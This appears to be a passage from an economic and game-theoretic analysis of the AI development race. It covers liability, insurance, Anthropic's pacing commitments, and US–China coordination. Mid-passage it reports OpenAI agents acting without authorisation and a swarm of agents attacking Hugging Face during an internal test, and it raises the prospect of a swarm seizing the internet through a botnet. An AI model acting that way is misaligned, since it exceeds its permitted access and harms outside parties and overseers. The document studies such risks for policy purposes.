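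States also ignore harm to foreigners, much as companies ignore harm to the public. If every life is valued at the US figure, human extinction would cost about 24 times as much as the death of all Americans. A US government that fully counted harm to its own citizens but none to foreigners would therefore ignore about 96 percent of the loss.

The strongest reason for a state to race is fear of its rival. If a company comes second and goes bankrupt, its staff can find other jobs, but the citizens of a conquered country have no comparable alternative. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* claims that a state may perceive coming second as infinitely bad, in which case no finite catastrophe could outweigh it.

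### Two games at once

A company and a state can therefore disagree about whether the prize outweighs the danger, even if both are right about their own stakes. The table applies Abraham and colleagues' one-shot game to four actors, using invented figures for the winner's margins. In every row, racing alone raises an actor's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points and creates a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, which a second racer does not increase.

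| Actor | Winner's margin | Gain from racing | Loss in a catastrophe | Expected catastrophe cost | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that counts only its market value | $1 trillion | $0.2 trillion | $1.75 trillion | $0.09 trillion | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Company whose founders value their lives at ten times their shares | $1 trillion | $0.2 trillion | $19 trillion | $0.96 trillion | Assurance game |
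| State that expects to lose only wealth by coming second | $100 trillion | $20 trillion | $4,850 trillion | $243 trillion | Assurance game |
| State that considers defeat half as bad as the death of its population | $2,425 trillion | $485 trillion | $4,850 trillion | $243 trillion | Prisoner's dilemma |

With these odds, an actor breaks a joint pause if it would lose more than a quarter as much by coming second as in a catastrophe. The same test applies to companies and states. The 2,800-fold difference between their losses doesn't decide who races, because the state's prize is larger too. A company that counts only its market value could lose nearly as much by falling behind as in a catastrophe, while a state would lose far less by falling behind unless it fears domination.

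Suppose the United States and China both expect to lose only wealth by coming second, while their companies care only about their own market value. Each government would stick to a joint slowdown if it trusted the other. But each company would gain by breaking it, and a foreign government that sees American companies racing can't easily tell whether Washington approves. A government can therefore credibly promise only as much restraint as it can enforce on its own companies.

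Governments can impose a rule that slows every domestic developer equally, which companies can't do. The rule doesn't change which developer is ahead, so none has to fear losing customers to the others. The government hardly minds which of them wins, because the money that one loses to another stays in the country. The country loses only some of its lead over foreign developers, which is what states compete for. If the government trusts its foreign rival, it can use the rule to solve the companies' dilemma. If it doesn't, it may refuse to slow down companies that would happily accept a rule binding all of them.

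Conversely, a government that fears defeat can push cautious founders to go faster. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions that Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists the Pentagon among its risks. The clash was not about how quickly Anthropic developed its models, but it suggests that refusing a government can hurt a developer's business.

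### How governments change a company's payoffs

The company that counts only its market value gains $200 billion by racing, against an expected loss of $87.5 billion from a catastrophe. Governments can change either amount.

A subsidy that a company receives at any speed doesn't change its gain from racing, but cheap computing that it receives only if it expands increases that gain. The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* describes a report that investment in OpenAI from the United Arab Emirates might come with additional computing capacity. If so, the deal would lower OpenAI's cost of moving fast as well as making it richer.

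Government contracts could strengthen or weaken the incentive to race, depending on who receives them. If a government promised $300 billion of orders to whichever company came first, the winner's margin would grow to $1.3 trillion and the gain from racing would rise to $260 billion. If it promised the same orders to the runner-up, the gain would fall to $140 billion, which is still more than the cost of the danger. The government would have to promise the runner-up more than $560 billion of orders before a joint pause became stable. A contract that required slower, safer development would discourage racing more directly, because a company that raced could lose it.

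Export controls on advanced chips slow foreign developers, but not domestic competitors that buy the same chips. The controls may reduce the pressure on a country's leading company by making its lead over foreign rivals more secure. But in Roussel and colleagues' model, a wider gap also gives the laggard more reason to refuse a joint pause.

Licensing could change the company's choice. If developers had to pass safety tests before releasing a model, cutting corners would save less time. If the advantage fell from 20 to 8 percentage points, the gain from racing would drop to $80 billion, just below the cost of the danger, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game.

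The threat of losing a licence is more powerful. If the whole $1.75 trillion depended on a licence, and racing brought a 12 percent chance of losing it, racing would cost the company an expected $210 billion, more than the $200 billion it would gain. Because the penalty falls only on the company that breaks the rules, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The threat works only if inspectors catch enough offenders and the government is willing to close down a national champion.

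Fudenberg and Koh note the criticism that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A licence that kept newcomers out would do that. Keeping them out would also make the licence more valuable, so losing it would hurt a company more.

### Liability for damage that nobody can insure

Courts can make a company take the public's losses into account only up to the amount it can pay. Insurance could raise that amount, and if insurers charged more for risky conduct, the company would have a reason to be careful every year, not only after a disaster. But Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident may be more than any single insurer, or possibly the whole industry, could cover. Moran says advocacy groups are already suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm.

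*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes copying the liability rules for nuclear power. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for certain severe accidents, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Liability would also be exclusive, meaning victims could claim only from the developer, which would reduce lawsuits. A cap on liability would make the risk insurable.

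One objection to a cap on liability is that it encourages recklessness. The paper's answer is that a company's solvency already limits what it can pay, but this argument is weaker now that developers are worth so much. A company worth $1.75 trillion might be able to pay many times the $20 billion that insurers could mostly cover, so a cap at that level would protect it from losses it could have borne.

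The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to make developers pay for disasters whose costs would exceed a liability cap or bankrupt them. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) summarises his proposal, in which courts would add punitive damages for smaller accidents that tend to go with uninsurable risks. Suppose one disaster that kills 100 million people could be expected for every million such accidents. For each accident, the company would be charged a millionth of the disaster's cost, or $1.4 billion, even if the accident itself did only $10 million of damage. The company would pay for the catastrophe in advance, while it still had money and courts still existed.

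But if one disaster could be expected for every 100,000 accidents, the right amount of damages would be $14 billion, and nobody knows the true ratio. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* doubts that courts and juries could estimate it, or that suitable warning accidents would be easy to find. It adds that such damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. They would also give companies only a vague idea of which precautions to take. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which favours liability for whoever deploys an unsafe system, similarly assumes that small and existential disasters come from the same failures.

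The paper proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge each developer a premium based on its risk. A developer would then know before an accident how much money each precaution saved it. At the US value per life, a fair premium for a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of 100 million deaths would be $14 billion, about a sixth of Anthropic's annualised revenue. At 1 in 10,000 it would be $142 billion, more than the annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI combined. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimate that, under rapid progress, AI as a whole has about a 0.2 percent chance each year of causing an even deadlier event. If they are roughly right, developers couldn't afford the premium without making their systems much safer, and the government would have to either shut them down or undercharge them.

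A government that insures AI companies against survivable disasters has a financial reason to charge enough, since it would have to pay for the damage. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* concedes that this reason disappears for extinction, because the government couldn't pay either. The premium for that risk would depend on the judgment of officials who may fear a foreign rival more than the companies they insure.

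## What developers and governments did in 2025 and 2026

Limited liability gives companies a reason to race and governments a reason to restrain them. But in the United States in the autumn of 2026, the heads of several leading developers called for slower progress, and President Trump rejected the idea. A developer's delays are better evidence of how it weighs the prize against the danger than its statements are, because holding back a model costs far more money than endorsing an essay.

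### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of capability and the safeguards its models would need at each. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The commitment applied whatever rivals did, as if the race were a harmony game, in which each player does best by cooperating even if the others don't.

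Anthropic first activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it narrowed that level's security standard the same month to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level was jailbreaks rather than stolen models. That may be right, but a company that writes its own conditions can also loosen them when they start to constrain it.

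In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the unconditional commitment. It now described catastrophic risk as a collective action problem, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation hadn't arisen yet. According to Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in its press statement.

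This is the argument about added risk, combined with something like Tan's saviour premium. Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons when it announced the change. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left the company with a weak case for asking others to act. Some planned safeguards might also be impossible for a single company to put in place, since RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

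The new commitments depend on what rivals do. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It leads, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
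| There is strong evidence that all competitors at this level can make such an argument | To delay until its own precautions match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close, and their precautions are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

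The first row resembles the behaviour of the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, which waits at the threshold while its follower catches up. Their firms then pace together, whereas Anthropic is free to race once it has lost its lead, unless it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful. In the second row, Anthropic behaves like a player in an assurance game. The last row describes the position that frontier companies are most often in. Anthropic therefore promises restraint when it has least to lose or when its rivals are also restrained, but promises none in the close race that most worries the modellers.

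### Employees ask for a way to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They wanted the option of buying time but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic also endorsed the letter as a company (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

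If the signatories meant what they wrote, they don't think the game is a deadlock, in which both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. But the letter doesn't show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because the players want joint restraint in both. Tools for checking on each other would be enough in an assurance game, while a prisoner's dilemma would also require penalties. One signatory, John Schulman of the company Thinking Machines, valued the letter because it helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Cooperation in an assurance game depends on this kind of shared expectation.

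### OpenAI's pauses and Amodei's proposal

OpenAI had by then begun to see its agents act without authorisation. It paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Later in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, at what it called a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 that autumn.

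These pauses are better evidence than a letter, but it is less clear what they are evidence of. Another escape could have hurt OpenAI's customers, brought lawsuits and provoked regulators. A company that cared only about its own business might have stopped for a few weeks for those reasons alone.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also argued that the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been far more dangerous if it had been more capable and had the same faults. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of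 damage.

Amodei claimed that if alignment stands still, the damage from an accident rises with capability. He also thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced systems go wrong, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, he was saying that time had become a better input to safety, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

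Anthropic committed itself to only one of the three parts of his plan, giving outside evaluators such as METR access similar to that of employees. The other two were coordination among companies in democratic countries, some of which would need government support because of competition law, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He wanted to do this without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also backed restricting China's access to advanced chips.

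Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, promised to admit evaluators too, and said companies needn't wait for an exemption from competition law. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. He also linked it to his company's call for an industry standards body. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors but also wanted to spread AI's benefits faster and prevent a few companies from having control.

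Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". He then said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would give up much of the revenue from racing but keep part of the danger, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, not through a product.

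The largest cloud companies kept increasing their capital spending throughout, and xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. This doesn't prove that the calls for restraint were empty, since computing power can also serve customers and safety research, but the companies were acquiring the means to race again whenever they chose.

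### The six-week delay

Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first, but he was convinced that developers had to slow down enough to proceed safely.

Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The company wanted time to improve alignment and to prevent theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that no security incident caused the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, given that American frontier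 companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Small-scale research continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), but Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It said it would wait longer if its precautions weren't good enough by January.

For a rough calculation, suppose such a delay had held back all of Anthropic's growth, about 14 percent a month in October, for six weeks. Its revenue would have been about a sixth lower, or $13 billion a year at October's rate, which is roughly 0.8 percent of its $1.75 trillion market value. A company that considered only its market value would accept that cost if the delay made a catastrophe 0.8 percentage points less likely. The true cost is surely lower, because Anthropic kept selling existing models and running smaller experiments. Protecting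 the weights also stops rivals from stealing Anthropic's lead, so the company had a reason to accept the delay apart from preventing catastrophe.

Outsiders can't check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. It still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic's October share prospectus disclosed one of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November.

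Amodei also proposed a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic began with an experimental wait of 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls this absurdly short. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models remain once AI begins to improve itself. Waiting 14 days for each would add 12 weeks. The proposed legal wait would add 12 to 18 months, which is much closer to the year or two that Amodei had said would make a real difference. Both totals overstate the delay, since researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

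A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, which developers would relax as safeguards improved. They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, and said that OpenAI would publish its figures. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future, but they also thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

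### Governments

The federal government moved away from regulating AI for most of this period. After Trump revoked Biden's order on safety testing in January 2025, supporters of federal preemption tried to block state AI regulation without replacing it with national rules. When Amodei proposed slowing down, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times dismissed the proposal as an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance.

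Both governments still took small steps towards coordination. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. At the end of November, Amodei singled out the hotline for praise among the steps taken with China. Neither agreement limits the speed of development. A hotline helps even governments that intend to race, because it makes them less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

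Laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. This makes developers' precautions easier to compare, which is useful in an assurance game, but publishing a framework doesn't slow development.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader accepts a joint pause more readily than the laggard. China's reaction fits the laggard's position, but the American reaction fits the leader's only if Trump puts an enormous value on victory or thinks the danger is small. His remark suggests that he values victory highly, but it doesn't show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

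### Why developers asked for restraint

Even a company that cares only about its market value can gain from a rule that slows everybody, which makes the developers' requests for one less surprising. Limited liability is a reason to expect companies to refuse to slow down much alone, but not to expect them to oppose such a rule. It is harder to explain why they delayed anything voluntarily and why the government didn't want to adopt the rule.

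Fear for their own lives is plausibly part of the answer, since Amodei and many of his staff hold shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. The political writer Dave Karpf, a critic, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone Anthropic's share offering.

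Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked for a slowdown, which might have protected its lead. But Anthropic could have acted from both that motive and fear, because being ahead makes restraint easier to accept. Protecting a lead doesn't explain why OpenAI and xAI agreed, since they earned less than Anthropic. However, agreeing required little of them, and Musk's company sells Anthropic data-centre capacity, as International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports.

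Others saw this as publicity before a share offering. Warnings that a product may be dangerously powerful also advertise its power, and the September essay came two months before Anthropic's listing. But the prospectus presented the training delay as a risk to investors, and the company publicised it widely only after the shares were sold. When it did, the shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Investors apparently didn't expect the six-week delay to cost much, though index funds also had to buy the shares that day. Altman called an OpenAI listing in 2026 "ill-advised" because of safety concerns, but he gave up little, because his finance chief had already spoken of 2027 as the earliest date.

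Developers may also want to write their own rules. Karpf argues that Anthropic asks the government to require what Anthropic already does, and that evaluators who work in its offices and may hope for jobs there won't stay independent. This criticism only partly applies to Amodei's November proposals, because they include measures that a company seeking only protection from regulation and lawsuits would be unlikely to request. He wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of dangerous models, states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to stay liable for harm even if they comply with the new rules.

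The evidence isn't enough to tell these motives apart. It covers a handful of companies and one American administration, and within five months the same people went through a serious security incident, a record share offering, faster AI progress and an election that changed the balance of power in Washington.

### Whether rivals followed

Whether restraint spreads matters more to a competitor than the motives behind it, because Tan's cancellation holds only if a rival will deploy regardless. Precautions that required little sacrifice did spread. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to its 2023 policy within months. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within a day. Amodei credits recruitment for some of this. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those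 companies then take more interest in that practice. The promises have weakened in practice, though. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies let evaluators in but, to protect their intellectual property, don't give them the full access an employee has.

Restraint that weakened a developer's competitive position didn't spread in the same way. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later estimated that the company had lost a significant part of its several-month lead by doing so. Its rivals evidently used the time to catch up. When Amodei announced the six-week delay, OpenAI responded by proposing shared limits rather than a delay of its own.

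That is some evidence for Tan's assumption, but rivals could hardly have matched a slowdown they couldn't observe. OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. If companies published perplexity figures that outsiders could confirm, competitors could roughly gauge each other's speed.

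## What follows from each ordering

Being able to estimate a rival's speed helps in any race, but whether it is enough to sustain an agreement depends on whether the prize or the cost of catastrophe is growing faster. The table uses Abraham and colleagues' one-shot game and starts each case with a gain from racing of 16 and an expected catastrophe cost of 20. While the cost exceeds the gain, the countries are in an assurance game, and the table shows how confident each must be that the other will show restraint. Once the gain exceeds the cost, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the table shows the expected penalty needed to stop a country from breaking an agreement.

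| Generations of AI | Gain doubles, cost grows by half | Gain grows by half, cost doubles | Both double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 and 20: 80% confidence | 16 and 20: 80% confidence | 16 and 20: 80% confidence |
| 1 | 32 and 30: penalty above 2 | 24 and 40: 60% confidence | 32 and 40: 80% confidence |
| 2 | 64 and 45: penalty above 19 | 36 and 80: 45% confidence | 64 and 80: 80% confidence |
| 3 | 128 and 67.5: penalty above 60.5 | 54 and 160: 34% confidence | 128 and 160: 80% confidence |

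### If the gain from racing grows faster

The countries end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where trust isn't enough and they need enforcement. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty in the third generation has to be 121 instead of 60.5.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to small violations. They find few concrete enforcement proposals and mention severe economic sanctions as a baseline. Inspections can also reveal secrets, so inspectors need methods that show little beyond whether a country is complying.

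In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher kind of enforcement called mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to derail the project by sabotage or cyberattack, or with missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that missiles might become the only workable threat if projects were better defended, and that a state might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training a dangerous system there. Better algorithms and training spread over many sites would eventually make large data centres unnecessary, so there would be no obvious target. They conclude that deterrence could gain time, but they can't say whether it would make nuclear escalation more or less likely than a race would.

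If the gain is growing faster, the countries should agree as early as possible, while a small penalty is still enough. The penalty also has to grow with the prize. A fixed penalty of 20 would sustain the agreement through the second generation but not the third.

### If the expected cost of the added risk grows faster

If the cost of catastrophe grows faster, the countries stay in an assurance game, or enter one if they started in a prisoner's dilemma. They still need reassurance, but less with each generation of AI. Inspections too crude to give the 80 percent confidence needed at the start may easily give the 34 percent needed three generations later.

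If each racing country adds its own danger, the race can become a harmony game, in which each country does better by holding back whatever the others do. A country then needs only accurate information to hold back. For example, racing might gain a country 54 but add an expected loss of 160. If the country thought the danger was a third of its true size, it would put the loss at about 53 and race. Sharing test results and accident reports could therefore do more than a treaty to encourage restraint.

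A late agreement can work in this case, provided that nobody has won the race and no disaster has happened in the meantime.

### If both grow together

If the prize for winning and the cost of catastrophe grow in proportion, the countries stay in the same game, and each needs the same confidence that its rival will hold back. But misplaced trust does more damage. A country that holds back while its rival races loses 16 at the start and 128 three generations later. Agreeing early is better because mistakes do less harm then and each side can build a record of keeping its word.

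There is good reason to expect the prize and the cost of catastrophe to rise together. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, because the capability that would make winning decisive also makes loss of control and war more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar case. A state that expects a rival's AI to dominate it has a reason to attack before the AI is ready. AI might also find the missiles and submarines that a country relies on to retaliate after a nuclear strike, and governments might keep their weapons ready for immediate launch if they merely believed it could. The winner would also have to stay in control of its AI to benefit from it, and the rapid self-improvement that could create a decisive lead makes losing control more likely.

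A country can provoke an attack by pulling ahead, so the danger of war is a reason not to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning would be decisive. They suggest that a country whose AI had reached level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but perhaps not one only slightly behind. Rivals could also steal the leading model, since AI companies are generally thought to reach only the second or third of five levels of cybersecurity. If these doubts are right, winning brings a smaller advantage, but rivals also have less reason to start a war. The two arguments against racing therefore partly weaken each other, unless governments wrongly believe that winning is decisive.

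Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make their argument with four payoff tables. The first reflects the view of those who favour racing, and each later table changes one kind of payoff. The next table combines the four, and its last column gives how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it holds back too.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races | Game | Confidence needed |
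|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| A mutual race brings many catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| Coming first may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline | 100% |
| Cooperation makes joint restraint more valuable | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game | 33% |

They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the numbers. However, the order alone doesn't show how hard cooperation would be. If joint restraint were worth 3.2 instead of 5, the order in the last row would be the same, but each country would need to be 83 percent confident that the other would show restraint.

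The assurance game appears only in the last row, where the value of joint restraint rises from 3 to 5. Much of that increase comes from a working system of cooperation, including inspections and joint safety research, which the countries would still have to create. Without that system, they would remain on the borderline.

In another respect, the numbers understate the case for restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the payoff for catastrophic risk only when both countries race, although they accept that most of the risk exists even if only one does. If a catastrophe cost of 1.5 applied whenever anyone raced, the first row would become 3, 2.5, 0.5 and −1.5. That is an assurance game, in which each country needs to be 80 percent confident that the other will show restraint, even if winning is decisive and cooperation brings no extra benefit. With a cost of 0.5, it would still be a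 prisoner's dilemma, because the cost has to exceed 1, the advantage of racing alone over joint restraint.

A large prize and a large catastrophe don't by themselves make restraint rational. Suppose a government considers defeat half as bad as a catastrophe, and breaking a joint pause would raise its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. It should keep the pause only if breaking it would add more than 10 points of catastrophe risk. If defeat and catastrophe were both ten times worse, the threshold would still be 10 points. Katzke and Futerman's argument supports restraint if greater capability raises the probability of catastrophe enough to cross that threshold.

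Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is more pessimistic about agreements on AI. His index of how hard it is to cooperate rises from about 1,000 for today's competition (though his own ratings work out to nearly 1,600) to 3,981 for transformative AI. He argues that a larger shared loss makes failure worse without making cooperation easier. But he assumes that racing is each side's best move whatever the other does, so his index can't show a growing shared loss turning a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

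### The case for keeping a lead

People who want to keep a lead over China can accept that the danger is growing and still argue that only a country with a comfortable lead can slow down without being overtaken when its systems become dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports them, since its leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. They can add that alignment researchers need the most advanced systems, to study and to use as research assistants, so slower AI development would also slow alignment research. If they are also more careful than their rival, they have the motive that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the saviour premium.

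Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities also do little good if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails them. And better AI can't do much to speed up legislation, or an agreement with China that removes the loser's reason to start a war.

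This is a good answer to a country that intends to race to the end. It is weaker against a country that would stop and use its lead for safety work. A country a year ahead could pause for almost a year and still be first. But it would have to keep its model from being stolen, and its efforts to build the lead might make its rival speed up. It would also have to stop when the time came, which no team did in Intelligence Rising. A lead is therefore a reasonable substitute for an agreement only if it is large, secure and held by a country willing to give it up.

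The answer also depends on whether the rival is already racing. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and anyone could download many leading models. A country that tried to win a race could therefore start one. Since then, the largest American technology companies have greatly increased their spending and Trump has described AI as a contest to be won, so this argument for restraint is now weaker.

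### Changing the stakes

Rivals can also try to change the stakes. A windfall clause, a pledge to give away part of any enormous profit, would reduce the winner's margin, and Bova and colleagues calculate when firms would gain by signing one.

With two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, in Armstrong's terms, the probability of disaster without a clause is 23 percent. Each firm then expects a payoff of 0.58, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0. If both pledge the whole prize, neither gains by cutting corners, and the race becomes completely safe. Each firm's payoff is then 1, minus however much it dislikes seeing the prize go to good causes, so both gain by signing if they consider that less than 42 percent as bad as a disaster. With five firms instead of two, this limit is 67 percent. With two firms and an enmity of 1, it is 71 percent, so firms are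 more willing to sign when the winner's margin is larger.

The revenue-sharing clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so no firm has to sacrifice alone, but any firm can block it by refusing to sign. A winner might also become powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep the money. Bova and colleagues leave clauses between countries to future research. Governments could share AI revenue with a rival, but it is hard to see how they would share military superiority.

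In Tan's model, the winner has to share much more of the prize. In the earlier example with a catastrophe cost of 100, each state deploys once AGI is worth more than 1.1, although the two together benefit only above 23.3. Giving the loser a quarter of the prize raises the deployment threshold only to 2.2. The loser has to receive 47.6 percent to raise it to 23.3, and 49.8 percent to close the gap if the catastrophe cost is 1,000. At exactly half, neither state has any reason to give anything up to go first, and Tan accepts some excess delay as a safeguard against misjudging the danger.

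Private liability changes the cost of catastrophe by imposing a loss on whoever deploys but not on its rival. Tan proposes that developers deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy a system without independent safety certification. They would lose it whether or not a disaster followed, so someone would still be there to collect it. He calculates that the deposit should be twice the catastrophe cost, or 200 in the example, which he concedes is impossible in practice.

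In Tan's equation, however, a developer loses the deposit only if its system turns out to be unsafe, which has a probability of 10 percent. If a developer were certain to lose the deposit for skipping certification, as in his description, a deposit of 20 would deter it as much as a 10 percent chance of losing 200. For an AGI worth 5, any deposit above 3.5 would be enough, because leading is worth 3.5 more than following. The necessary deposit would then have to grow with the prize. Tan warns that a leader might still accept the loss in exchange for total dominance, and no authority could force a superpower to make the deposit.

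Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a way to lower the probability of catastrophe without such an authority. A broker would match AI laboratories that could benefit from sharing computing power, data or research findings. Because sharing speeds up both laboratories, the broker would charge a fee, known as a Pigouvian tax, equal to the extra expected harm. It would spend the money on alignment research until AI was safe enough to eliminate Tan's suicide region, in which states deploy AI even though they expect it to leave them worse off.

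That goal is hard to reach if the loser gets little. In Tan's example, the danger would have to fall from 10 percent to 0.5 percent if the loser received a quarter of the prize, and to about 0.13 percent if it received a tenth. If the loser got nothing, the region would stay open as long as any danger remained, so the broker can succeed only if the loser gets some of the prize.

The fee is a second problem, because it can exceed what laboratories gain by cooperating. Suppose two laboratories each have a project worth 5 that is growing by 30 percent a year, and five years of safety research have made safe deployment 90 percent likely. By Kapelko's formulas, the fee at a catastrophe cost of 100 is about three times the laboratories' gain, so they wouldn't pay it. At a cost of 10, the fee is about a third of their gain. Kapelko expects the benefits of cooperation to exceed any reasonable fee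 by a wide margin, but in this example the broker would lose its customers as the danger grew.

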